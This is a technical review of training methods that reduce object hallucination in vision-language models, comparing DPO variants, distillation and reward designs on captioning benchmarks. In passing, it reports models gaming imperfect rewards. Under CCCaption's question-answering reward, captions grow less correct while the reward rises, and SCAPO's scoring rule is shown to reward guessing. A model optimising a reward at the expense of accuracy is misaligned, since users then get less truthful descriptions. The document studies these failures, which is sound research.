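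Yang and colleagues checked this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. Ordinary DPO barely changed the probability of the revised text. This result fits their conclusion but not quite the mechanism they proposed, because a rise in probability large enough to shrink the weight should have shown up. A simpler explanation is that DPO took small steps, since its starting learning rate was 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate they used for supervised fine-tuning.

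The RLAIF-V study provides more direct evidence that the source matters. Its team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on prompts from the RLHF-V data, once with preferred answers the model had written and once with the human-corrected ones. The human-corrected answers were more accurate, but training on them led to a hallucination rate of 25.7% on Object HalBench, compared with 10.1% for the model's own answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that using the human-corrected answers let DPO pick up superficial differences between preferred and rejected answers, the problem that HA-DPO's rewording was meant to solve. The result would be explained equally well if the human-corrected answers had low probability under the reference model. HA-DPO's weak retest suggests that matching style is not enough, since its reworded answers matched each other but not LLaVA's own writing.

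### Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone

If the trouble is that the reference model rarely gives the corrected answers, a developer can change the reference model first. Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. The model answers 4,800 prompts.
2. GPT-4V scores each sentence and corrects the wrong ones with as few changes as possible.
3. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the corrected answers and on a second set of good answers from the RLAIF-V data.
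4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the reference model, and contrasts both kinds of good answer with the model's original ones.

In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B describes a man playing a video game in a living room with a potted plant nearby. GPT-4V changes the plant to a vase with flowers on the mantelpiece and leaves the sentence about the television unchanged. GPT-4V's feedback here also contains hallucinations, so the corrected answers are not a perfect standard.

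The DPO step also adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One contrasts the good answer paired with the original image against the same answer paired with a copy in which 30% of the pixels are masked. The other, an anchor, discourages the good answers from becoming less likely than they were at the start of training.

The team tested each step separately, so the results include supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone, the comparison that shows the effect of the rejected answers. The percentages are the share of AMBER descriptions with a false object, followed by coverage.

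| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% / 51.6% | 31.8% / 51.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 23.2% / 52.8% | 21.4% / 54.1% |
| DPO only | 22.6% / 48.0% | 27.5% / 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% / 47.9% | 12.8% / 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO without the two additions | 16.2% / 50.4% | 16.7% / 52.9% |

The rejected answers added little on their own. For the smaller model, DPO and supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination by about the same amount, but only DPO lowered coverage. For the larger model, supervised fine-tuning did better on both hallucination and coverage. This is good evidence that better demonstrations help a lot. The demonstrations here were minimal corrections of the model's own answers rather than a stronger model's free-form descriptions.

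After supervised fine-tuning, the contrast with rejected answers did help, halving the smaller model's hallucination rate again and cutting the larger model's by two fifths. The last row is the fairest measure of the contrast itself because it leaves out the masked images and the anchor. It shows a smaller but still clear improvement of 7.0 and 4.7 percentage points. In about 15% of descriptions, however, these models repeated their last words without stopping, so a developer could not use them as they are.

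Increasing the data from 600 to 4,800 examples barely improved the results of supervised fine-tuning alone, while the results of combining it with preference training kept improving. A plausible reason is that a few hundred corrections are enough to teach the model the style of a careful answer, and each additional rejected answer shows it another specific error.

These results make it hard to treat supervised fine-tuning and DPO as competing methods. Fine-tuning changed the smaller model much more than the DPO that followed, with a KL divergence of 0.276 per token on the 200 revised answers, compared with 0.025 for DPO. Yet DPO removed as many hallucinations as fine-tuning did. A study that compares a model before and after DPO measures only the effect of DPO, and its result depends on how good the earlier fine-tuning was.

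The results only partly support the claim that DPO needs the fine-tuning first. For the 7B model, the separate gains of 11.5 and 12.1 points nearly add up to the combined gain of 23.1, as expected if the two improvements were independent. For the 13B model, the combination gained 19.0 points and the separate steps 14.7 in total, so the order seems to matter. The combined runs also trained for longer than the fine-tuned ones, and the team did not report repeated runs. Some of the second gain required giving up coverage, which fell by 4.9 and 5.8 points between fine-tuning and the full method. The next section compares such models when they name the same number of objects.

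### Learning from one's own output without pairs

A model can also learn from its own answers with no rejected answer to compare them with. In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a second model (the teacher) gives its probabilities for the next token at every point along the way. Training moves the student's probabilities p towards the teacher's q by lowering

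Σᵥ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) )

summed over possible next tokens v. If the teacher puts all its probability on one token, this is exactly the loss in supervised fine-tuning. The difference is that the text so far is the student's own, mistakes included.

*Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy distillation to reading text. Vision-language models often correct misprints without being asked. If a page has "wcrsen" where the writer meant "worsen", a model tends to transcribe the ordinary word, which is a hallucination even though it is better English. In the paper's method, GAD-RL, the teacher receives the correct transcription as text, including any misprints, instead of the page image. It can therefore indicate that "c" comes next when the student is about to write "o".

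GAD-RL adds this guidance to GRPO. The GRPO reward measures how closely a transcription matches the page and, if the page has misprints, how many the transcription preserves. The table shows the share of altered words that two small models copied correctly on CHAOS-Bench, a set of 500 images of academic pages with changed characters.

| Training | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.4% |
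| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| GRPO | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| GRPO and constant distillation | 55.5% | 41.7% |
| GAD-RL | 59.9% | 56.4% |

The step from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO changes both the source of the answers and the use of contrast, so the step from GRPO to GAD-RL is more informative here. GRPO and GAD-RL both train on the student's own transcriptions, but GAD-RL adds a distillation signal that contains no preferred or rejected answer. Adding this signal raised the share by 8.4 points for one model and 3.8 for the other. Wang and colleagues never ran distillation without GRPO, so their results show that the signal helps when added to contrast, but not whether it can replace contrast.

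Constant distillation made Qwen3-VL-2B worse because a fixed teacher becomes less useful as the student improves. Wang and colleagues measured this with a Qwen3.5-2B student trained only with GRPO, using 1,000 test pages made in the same way as the training pages. Among the tokens in altered words that the student copied correctly, the teacher's first choice was wrong for 9.5% after 100 training steps and 42.9% after 300. In one case the student correctly wrote "wcrsen" and the teacher lowered its probability.

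GAD-RL therefore switches the teacher off for a page when any of the student's eight transcriptions scores at least 0.95, and otherwise reduces its influence as their average reward R rises, by the factor

( e^(−3R) − e^(−3) ) / ( 1 − e^(−3) )

This factor is 1 when R is 0, 0.18 when R is 0.5 and 0.02 when R is 0.9. Without it, the result for Qwen3.5-2B dropped from 59.9% to 54.1%. Removing the switch lowered the result by only 0.6 points, since the factor already makes the teacher's influence small on pages the student reads well.

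Some of what these models learned was specific to the training pages. The student trained with GRPO alone copied 98.1% of altered words on the 1,000 similar pages but only 51.5% on CHAOS-Bench. Transcription also has a single right answer, which makes a good teacher easy to build. A teacher for open descriptions would need a complete and correct account of each image.

### An experiment to separate source from contrast

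None of these comparisons varies the source of the preferred answers independently of whether rejected answers are used. An experiment could do so with one recent open model and several thousand images. The model would write eight answers per image, and a judge would check every claim. The model's best answer would be preferred answer A. Preferred answer B would be an answer from another model, chosen to match A in length and in its numbers of true and false claims. The rejected answer would always be the first model's worst.

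Four training runs would follow: supervised fine-tuning on A, supervised fine-tuning on B, DPO on A against the rejected answer, and DPO on B against the same rejected answer. Each run would need its own tuned learning rate, because a rate that suits one loss can leave a model trained with the other almost unchanged. Each would also need several random seeds, and the runs would need to be compared at equal coverage.

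A should beat B under both losses if the source of the preferred answers matters most, and DPO should beat supervised fine-tuning on both A and B if the contrast between preferred and rejected answers matters most. If Yang and colleagues are right, DPO will help with A but do little with B unless the model is first fine-tuned on B. RLAIF-V's swap of preferred answers resembles the two DPO runs, although its human answers differed from the model's in accuracy as well as source. The OPA-DPO ablation resembles the two runs on B. Neither experiment includes supervised fine-tuning on A, which would show how much of RLAIF-V's large improvement a model could get by imitating its own best answers.

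## The view that the gains come largely from saying less

A model can lower its hallucination rate without getting any better at interpreting images, by leaving uncertain objects out of its descriptions. Sceptics suspect that much of the improvement from preference training comes from this. In Yang and colleagues' tests on AMBER, the models with the lowest hallucination rates also mentioned fewer of the objects in the pictures. This is consistent with the sceptics' view, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

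CHAIRi is the share of named objects that are not in the image, so naming fewer objects doesn't automatically lower it. If every object a model names is equally likely to be false, a caption with half as many objects has the same expected rate. The sceptical argument holds only if errors are concentrated among the objects the model drops. Suppose a model names six objects in a photograph that contains eight. The first four are each 95% likely to be there, and the last two are each 60% likely. On average, one of the six is false, which gives a rate of 17% and coverage of 63%. If the model stops after four objects, the expected rate falls to 5% and coverage to 48%, even though its ability to recognise objects hasn't changed.

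Captions do tend to follow this pattern. Earlier studies that Lee cites found that hallucinated objects are more common late in a caption.

### Stopping the original model early

Lee measured how much of the improvement the original model can match just by stopping sooner. The experiment covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, one each trained with RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, CSR and HA-DPO. Each model described 500 COCO photographs and AMBER's 1,004 images in response to the prompt "Please describe this image in detail." The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token.

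To make the original model stop sooner, Lee added a constant b to the raw score of the end token at every position. With greedy decoding, the caption then ends at the first position where

log p(end) + b ≥ log p(likeliest other token)

Suppose that after one sentence about the kitchen photograph, the model gives "There" a probability of 60% and the end token 5%. Their logarithms differ by about 2.5, so the caption ends after that sentence if b is 3 and continues if b is 2. The constant affects only the end token, so the wording up to that point is the same. A positive b can therefore only shorten the original caption and adds no information about the image, and one run of the model is enough to work out the result for every positive b.

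Lee raised b until the original model's coverage matched that of a preference-trained model, then compared their hallucination rates. To avoid fitting b to the quirks of particular images, Lee chose it on half of them and made the comparison on the other half, over five random splits in both directions. The share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

share = (H_original − H_stopped) / (H_original − H_trained)

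where H is the CHAIRi of the original model, the original model stopped early, and the trained model.

The table shows the COCO results before any early stopping. The share of false object types and F1 both count each object type once per caption.

| Model | Words | Object types per caption | Coverage | CHAIRi | False object types | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 89.7 | 3.2 | 80.5% | 14.39% | 26.4% | 76.9 |
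| RLAIF-V | 93.4 | 2.2 | 68.4% | 3.39% | 7.4% | 78.7 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77.6 | 2.1 | 65.1% | 3.90% | 7.3% | 76.5 |
| CSR | 75.1 | 2.2 | 66.0% | 5.49% | 11.4% | 75.7 |
| HA-DPO | 83.5 | 2.8 | 76.2% | 12.07% | 21.5% | 77.3 |

All four trained models hallucinated less, but they also named fewer of the objects in the images. None had a significantly higher F1 than the original model, and on another 500 COCO images CSR's F1 was significantly lower, by 2.0 points. On average, the original named about 2.4 true and 0.85 false types of object per caption, while RLAIF-V named about 2.0 true and 0.16 false. RLAIF-V therefore removed nearly two false types for every true one it lost. Many users would accept that tradeoff, although it barely changes F1.

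Early stopping alone lowered the original model's CHAIRi from 14.39% to about 7.6% when its coverage matched RLAIF-V's. That is 61% of the drop to RLAIF-V's 3.39%. The next table shows this share for the three models with large gains, and the share when Lee matched caption length instead of coverage.

| Model | Equal coverage, COCO | Equal coverage, held-out COCO | Equal coverage, AMBER | Equal length, COCO |
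|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 61% | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 77% | 61% | 64% | 14% |
| CSR | 86% | 74% | 103% | 22% |

A share above 100% means the original model, stopped early, hallucinated slightly less than the trained model at the same coverage. HA-DPO's gain of 2.3 points is too small to give a stable share, and Lee found no significant advantage for it at equal coverage. The shares in the table are also uncertain, with 95% intervals on the first COCO set that extend about 13 points in each direction.

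The low figure for RLAIF-V on AMBER is a problem for the sceptical view. RLAIF-V lost 12 points of coverage on COCO but only 1.8 on AMBER, so early stopping had little to reproduce there. It is unclear why the two benchmarks differ so much for this model. They use different photographs and different lists of objects, and how much of RLAIF-V's gain comes from naming fewer objects depends on which list is used.

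### Why matching the length misses the effect

Comparing these models at equal caption length, as a developer worried about short captions might do, reveals almost nothing because the trained models still write long captions. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's (93 words against 90) but name one fewer type of object. At equal coverage, the trained models' captions are 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the early-stopped ones.

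For one photograph of a parked truck, the original LLaVA wrote a 99-word description that named a truck, a car, a fire hydrant and a traffic light, but only the truck was in the image. RLAIF-V's description named no objects on the COCO list, though it was only 17 words shorter. Training had removed the one correct object along with the three invented ones.

Lee also ran the reverse experiment, making the end token less likely so that the trained models would write more. If the models had only learned to stop early, the longer captions should have included the objects they had stopped mentioning. For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, the longer captions recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of the lost coverage on COCO. Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions repeated something already in the caption. In one example, RLAIF-V's caption described a couple cutting a cake, and the added text remarked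 on how lovely the moment was and mentioned the cake again.

The trained models did more than learn to stop sooner. In captions of at least 100 tokens, CHAIR-DPO and CSR mentioned objects nearly as often as the original model did between tokens 20 and 100, but introduced only 39% to 68% as many new types of object. Early stopping reproduces much of the score in a different way, and Lee does not claim that training works by changing when the model stops.

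The trained models mostly leave out objects that the original model named late in its captions. Lee sorted the correctly named objects in each original caption by when they first appeared. The three trained models dropped 3% to 7% of the objects in the first third of this order and 36% to 51% of those in the last third.

### What remains at equal coverage

At equal coverage, RLAIF-V kept an advantage of 4.3 to 5.0 CHAIRi points across the two COCO sets, CHAIR-DPO 2.4 to 4.6 and CSR 1.3 to 2.5. These gains are smaller than the published ones, but early stopping cannot explain them.

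Repeated mentions of true objects lower CHAIRi and may explain some of the remaining gain. At equal coverage on the first COCO set, CHAIR-DPO made 5.9 object mentions per caption and the early-stopped original model made 4.2. Multiplying these counts by each model's CHAIRi gives about 0.23 false mentions per caption for CHAIR-DPO and 0.26 for the early-stopped model, a much narrower gap than the one in CHAIRi. CSR made more false mentions than the early-stopped model at equal coverage, about 0.34 per caption against 0.29.

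The share of captions with at least one false object avoids this problem. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage over the early-stopped original, with 14.8% against 22.4%. CHAIR-DPO's advantage was smaller, at 14.0% against 18.6%, and CSR had none, at 21.0% against 20.0%. The three methods share a starting model and cut CHAIRi by similar amounts, yet only RLAIF-V's improvement looks substantial once coverage is equal. Lee cites concurrent work by Lingkai Bu and Qian Gao, who cut the original's captions to equal coverage in a different way and also found RLAIF-V's improvement the hardest to explain by saying less.

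Lee then tried to restore the lost objects. For each object that the original model had named with high confidence and the trained model had left out, a simple program added a sentence to the trained model's caption. On the held-out COCO images, this brought coverage to within one point of the original's 80.1%. The share of false object types rose to 21.6% for RLAIF-V, 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO and 25.8% for CSR, compared with 26.9% for the original. Compared with the original stopped early at the same coverage, only RLAIF-V still had a significant advantage, of 3.1 points.

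More than half of the restored objects were false, so part of what the trained models learned is useful caution. For the photograph of the truck, for example, the program added the truck but also the car and the fire hydrant. However, the program relied on the original model's judgement, so a better check on the candidates might recover the coverage with fewer false objects.

### How far Lee's results extend

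These results all come from one 2023 model, tested with one prompt and greedy decoding. CHAIRi ignores colours, numbers and positions, so Lee's experiment wouldn't detect whether a model that named fewer objects also described them more accurately.

Early stopping is only one way to make a model mention fewer objects. When Lee asked the original model to describe COCO images "briefly", it had a CHAIRi of 11.5% at 79.0% coverage, compared with 13.2% at the same coverage with the usual prompt and early stopping. The difference was significant on AMBER but not on COCO, so a better baseline might reproduce more of the trained models' gains than early stopping did.

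Preference training does not always reduce coverage. A version of LLaVA trained with POVID had slightly higher coverage than the original, at 81.4%, and Lee excluded it because there was no loss to explain. However, its CHAIRi was only 0.7 points lower than the original's, and the share of its captions with a false object was higher, at 58.0% compared with 47.2%. POVID therefore offers little evidence that preference training reduces hallucination without reducing coverage.

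Lee also excluded OPA-DPO, because its training changes the image encoder and Lee's software couldn't handle that. This is unfortunate, because Yang and colleagues tested OPA-DPO's steps separately on LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced hallucination about equally, but only DPO lowered coverage. Lower coverage therefore can't explain the gain from supervised fine-tuning, though it may explain part of the gain from DPO.

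### Other evidence that coverage falls

In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on up to 8,386 preference pairs with ordinary DPO and three variants that account for how serious each error is. The share of AMBER descriptions with a false object fell from 35.9% to between 25.1% and 26.9%, while coverage fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. They note that one would have to compare the captions image by image to tell how far these changes came from removing errors or from leaving out true details. They ran each method once and give no intervals.

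Lee's experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the gain comes from saying less. Stopping the original model early enough to lower its AMBER coverage to 50.0% reduced its AMBER CHAIR score from 7.5% to about 6.6%. In Alqahtani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary DPO reduced the score from 7.7% to 5.2%, with coverage at 49.9%. If the two set-ups are comparable, early stopping would account for roughly 0.9 of the 2.5 points. CHAIR and coverage can both fall even if most of the gain comes from something other than the lost coverage.

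The pattern also appears outside training. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six methods that adjust a model only while it generates text. Two lowered both hallucination and coverage, two lowered hallucination on COCO while keeping coverage, and two raised both hallucination and coverage.

### Paying the model for true objects

Researchers who defend preference training can reply that models mention less because developers have rewarded the wrong thing. Long and colleagues accept the sceptics' observation and extend it to reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model from 2025. When they rewarded whole answers only for a low hallucination rate, the rate fell to 4% and coverage collapsed. In a separate test that counts all the facts in a detailed description, the original model averaged 41.6 facts, compared with 31.7 after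 training with GRPO and 24.3 after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

Long and colleagues blame the single advantage that GRPO gives a whole answer, along with incomplete labels. COCO's labels cover few objects, so most true statements earn nothing. To fill the gaps, they built DOPA, a dataset of 5,000 COCO photographs, each labeled for the presence or absence of 160 types of object. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied the labels, and people checked random samples for each type until they found no errors in a new sample of 30. During training, the average answer contained 5.1 objects that could be checked against DOPA's labels, compared with 2.7 for COCO's.

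Their training method, SCAPO, splits each answer into parts of sentences and scores each part separately. With the settings they used, the reward rule comes down to four cases:

| What the part of the sentence contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| Any false object | −1 |
| No object on the list | −0.1 |
| Only true objects that the answer has already named | 0 |
| At least one new true object, and no false ones | +1 |

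Suppose the program splits the kitchen caption at its comma. "A person stands at the sink by the refrigerator" gets 1 point, and "with a cup and a knife on the counter" loses 1 point because of the knife. The training step makes the words in the first part more likely and those in the second less likely. "Cup" is still penalized because it is in the same part as "knife", but "sink" and "refrigerator" no longer are. If the caption continued "creating a cosy atmosphere", that part would lose 0.1 points. Unlike GRPO, SCAPO applies these rewards directly, without comparing the answer with others to the same prompt.

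Under this rule, a part that names one new object earns p − (1 − p) points on average, where p is the chance that the object is there. An object that is 60% likely earns 0.2 points, so the rule encourages the model to guess whenever it assigns an object a probability above 50%. A developer who wanted fewer errors would have to raise the penalty. A part also earns the same reward whether it names one new object or three, which may encourage the model to spread its objects over many short phrases.

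Long and colleagues compare methods by a caption score, the harmonic mean of coverage and precision. They count each type of object once per caption, as Lee does for F1, so repeating an object can't raise the score.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA-style labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 53.9 |
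| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Ordinary DPO improved all three scores, whereas none of Lee's four models significantly improved all three on COCO. The preference pairs came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own answers, which Qwen3.6-27B annotated. DPO therefore does not necessarily worsen the balance between errors and coverage, although accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell sharply here. SCAPO did best on all three scores and also raised the newer Qwen3-VL's scores by 2.8 to 6.0 points.

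The separate figures for hallucination and coverage show where SCAPO's improvement came from. Each cell gives the hallucination rate, then coverage.

| Labels used in SCAPO training | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA-style labels | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 15.1% / 64.3% | 11.8% / 50.5% | 4.9% / 64.0% |
| COCO labels | 13.9% / 78.8% | 11.6% / 52.0% | 4.6% / 66.1% |
| DOPA labels | 13.4% / 73.7% | 9.4% / 69.6% | 4.8% / 73.2% |

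Nearly all of the improvement is in coverage. On AMBER, the hallucination rate hardly changed. On COCO, the rate and coverage together imply that an average caption contained about as many false objects after SCAPO training as before, but 15% more true objects by the original labels and 38% more by the DOPA-style labels. This helps a blind user who wants a fuller description, but does little for someone who mainly wants fewer false statements.

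Training with COCO's labels had a narrower effect. Coverage of COCO's own 80 types rose by 14.5 points, but coverage of the longer DOPA list rose by only 1.5, so the model probably named fewer of the objects it wasn't rewarded for naming. Training with DOPA's labels carried over better to AMBER. Long and colleagues didn't train on AMBER's list, though it probably overlaps with DOPA's. They also report that SCAPO kept the total number of facts in a description close to the original model's. If the captions named many more listed objects with about the same number of facts, they may have included fewer details of other kinds, such as colours or actions.

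MMHal-Bench, which uses a different kind of question, gives some evidence of fewer errors. The share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a drop of six answers out of 96.

Long and colleagues' explanation of the problem is only partly convincing. When they also trained the model with the caption score as a reward for the whole answer, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate rose too, to 17%. Shared credit therefore doesn't force a model to name fewer objects, but a reward that penalises errors and ignores omissions does. Scoring parts of sentences seems to help mainly by keeping errors down as coverage grows.

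Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *CCCaption* that when the reward counts only how many questions about the image another model can answer from the caption, captions become less correct late in training even as the reward keeps rising. Tang and colleagues therefore use a weighted average of that reward and a separate check of each claim against the image.

### Rewards that count omissions

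Lists of objects leave out most of what a good description contains. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) bases its reward for long captions on an AI judge instead of a fixed list. The judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, then checks each one against the image to decide whether the model, the reference, both or neither is wrong. It counts omitted details as errors, along with vague phrases where the image is clear.

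If the judge lists D differences, E_model and E_ref are the weighted numbers of errors in the two captions, and W is the largest weight, the two versions of the reward are

relative reward = ½ − ½ · (E_model − E_ref) / (W · D)

model-only reward = 1 − E_model / (W · D)

Suppose there are ten equally weighted differences, and the model is wrong on three and the reference on five. The relative reward is then 0.6 and the model-only reward is 0.7. Captions with no differences get a neutral reward, because otherwise a very short caption could earn the maximum reward by making no claims to compare.

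The experiments started from Qwen3-VL-32B, which had first learned to imitate captions by Gemini 3 Pro. With GRPO and a judge that gave each caption one overall score, hallucinations fell quickly, captions became much shorter and the number of missing facts rose. This repeats Long and colleagues' finding in a model more than four times as large, with a general judge instead of object labels. The rewards based on differences kept captions longer. The weights given to serious errors then determined the balance, as the average numbers per caption on 160 images with human descriptions show:

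| Weights for minor, moderate and serious errors | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

From the top row to the bottom, there are two fewer hallucinations for each additional missing fact. The trade-off remains, but a developer can see it and choose a point on it. With one overall score, the judge decides how to weigh missing facts against hallucinations, and the developer can't see how.

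Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and the captions the model was trained to imitate, scored the model during training, and counted the errors reported in the table, so the figures could partly reflect what it tends to miss. Human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of its labels. A second judge, GPT-5.2, agreed only loosely with its ranking of captions, with a correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. Omissions are harder to judge because the judge has to detect what isn't in the caption. Without a human description for comparison, the judge found about half as many missing facts in the same captions.

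A separate captioning benchmark supports the main result. Average F1 across nine kinds of detail was 69.5 before reinforcement learning. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward and fell to 67.9 or 65.8 with one overall score, depending on whether the judge saw a reference. For counting objects, the relative reward raised F1 from 44.1 to 49.8, while the overall score without a reference lowered it to 31.1.

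In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, improved in both correctness and completeness. Their judge also compares a caption with a reference and uses the image to settle disagreements, but it scores correctness and completeness separately. On CapMAS, a test of detailed captions, factuality rose from 76.3 to 86.4 and coverage from 71.3 to 74.2. On another test, precision rose from 82.7% to 86.4% and recall from 55.6% to 60.9%.

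They argue that even a poor reference can teach a better model, using a simplified calculation. Suppose an image contains N facts and the reference mentions m of them at random. A caption with c correct facts covers all m with probability

P(complete) = c/N · (c − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)

and e false claims all miss the reference's facts, and so escape detection, with probability

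P(undetected) = (N − m)/N · (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − m − e + 1)/(N − e + 1)

Suppose there are 20 facts about an image and the reference mentions three of them. A caption with 10 correct facts then passes the completeness check 11% of the time, and one with 15 passes 40% of the time. A caption always does better with more correct facts and worse with more false ones, however many facts the reference mentions. The best possible caption is therefore complete and free of errors, even if the reference is incomplete and contains errors.

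The calculation also shows a weakness, since two false claims both escape detection 72% of the time in this example. The true detection rate could be lower, because references in practice don't mention facts at random. They tend to cover the main subject, while models often invent small things in the background. And even though a perfect caption exists, a model that is unsure whether an object is there must still either name it and risk an error or leave it out and risk an omission.

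The measured results matter more than the derivation. People judging 500 images ranked Lu and colleagues' model first for factual correctness, but the team's automatic reward matched people's preferences in only 61.1% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

### Comparing whole curves

The newer experiments show that preference training can reduce the hallucination rate without reducing coverage. They don't overturn Lee's result, which concerns models trained with earlier methods. For CSR in particular, saying less explains nearly all of the gain.

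They do raise the opposite doubt, that a model can gain coverage by learning to write more thorough captions without getting better at recognizing what is in an image. Long and colleagues trained and tested SCAPO with the prompt "Describe this image." The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B may treat that as a request for a moderately detailed description, and might name many of the same objects as the SCAPO-trained model if asked to list them all. In that case, SCAPO would have taught it how much detail to give.

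Researchers could test this by applying Lee's method to both models and in both directions. They would vary the end token's score and the prompt, from "briefly" to "name everything you can see", and plot each model's hallucination rate against its coverage. If SCAPO has only changed how much the model names, the two curves should coincide. If the trained model also distinguishes objects in the image from merely likely ones more reliably, its curve should be lower at the coverage levels both models reach.

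The test should count each type of object once and include types that the reward never covered, since the COCO-label experiment suggests that models learn to name the objects they are rewarded for naming. People would need to check colours, counts and positions in at least a sample of the captions. Adding a model fine-tuned on the best answers from the same training run would extend the comparison to supervised fine-tuning. With greedy decoding, one run per prompt gives every point where a caption could have stopped earlier, so most of the work would be the human checks.

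Even a lower curve wouldn't show where the improvement came from. A model could make its captions more accurate by learning which objects are usually safe to mention in a kitchen, without attending more closely to the photograph.

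## Whether preference training makes the model use the image

A preferred answer often differs from a rejected one in wording as well as accuracy. For example, it may be shorter, or leave out decorative details that tend to be false. If the wording is enough to tell the two apart, a model can learn the preference without checking either answer against the image.

Suppose DPO multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor w(y) that depends only on its wording, then rescales the results to sum to one. Both answers in a pair share an image, so the rescaling cancels and the margin is

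β log( w(y⁺) / w(y⁻) )

This expression does not include the image, yet the loss can decrease on every pair. The trained model's output would still depend on the image, because the model would start from the original model's probabilities, which do. But if it had learned that captions mentioning a knife are usually rejected, it would mention knives less often whether or not the kitchen had one.

### How well wording separates the answers

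Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained reward models built from InternVL2-8B on three sets of preference pairs, with and without the images. Their results are also relevant to DPO, which uses the same loss as a reward model. The table shows how often each model correctly ranked new pairs from the same set it was trained on.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
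|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Reward models given no images came within 1.7 points of those given images. Answer length explains little of this, because accuracy fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. In POVID, where GPT-4V inserted the errors, the rejected answers often contain description unrelated to the question, which a reward model can learn to penalize. The RLHF-V result is more surprising, because annotators had rewritten only the faulty parts of each answer.

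These cues don't transfer well. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% on new pairs from their own set but 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Li and colleagues then gave more weight to the training pairs that a text-only model got wrong, which raised the average on the other two sets to 78.5%. The images therefore contained useful information that ordinary training had left unused.

### Training with the images removed

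In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the first clear test of whether DPO itself makes a model use the image. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

This result is striking, but ordinary DPO had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 on 96 questions, so there was little improvement that the images could have explained. The preference pairs also came from a dataset of answers by 12 different models, so differences in style were probably easy to find.

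Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, report a similar result for text. They gave models an accurate caption with each image and found that removing the caption barely changed the DPO margin. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a model that can make out the image needs the caption less.

### The two terms in mDPO

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares the same preferred answer under the true image m and a damaged image m′, which they make by random cropping:

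L_image = −log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | m) / p_ref(y⁺ | m) ) − β log( p(y⁺ | m′) / p_ref(y⁺ | m′) ) )

The answer is the same on both sides, so the factor w(y⁺) cancels. Only the rescaling can differ between the two images. To lower this loss much, the model has to make the answer depend more on the image.

The second term, the anchor, discourages the preferred answer from losing probability, which ordinary DPO allows:

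L_anchor = −log σ( β log( p(y⁺ | m) / p_ref(y⁺ | m) ) − δ )

Wang and colleagues set δ to zero. The gradient of the anchor term is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for the preferred answer, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes more likely. The anchor therefore trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, which makes mDPO partly supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER descriptions with a false object | AMBER coverage |
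|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, none | 2.11 | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 2.19 | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 24.5% | 52.4% |

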